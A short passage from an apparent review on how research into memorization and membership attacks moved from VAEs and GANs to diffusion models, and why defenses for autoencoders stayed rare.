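Research on memorization followed the most popular generators. *Iterative Ensemble Training with Anti-Gradient Control for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a shift from GANs and language models to diffusion models. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) cites at least nine papers on membership attacks against diffusion or text-to-image models and at least two on defenses against such attacks. Researchers who wanted to protect a widely used generator had little reason to study stand-alone VAEs.

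This shift came too late to explain the original lack of research on defenses. Sun and colleagues already described defenses as rare in 2021, before latent diffusion models became widely used. At that time, GANs were the main alternative drawing researchers' attention, as the counts in Mohus and Li's review show.

The newer systems have brought some researchers back to autoencoders. Lee and colleagues strengthened a VAE because Stable Diffusion depends on one, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues studied tokenizers because language models use them to read images. Both groups worked on altered images, while many of the new privacy defenses protect only the diffusion network.
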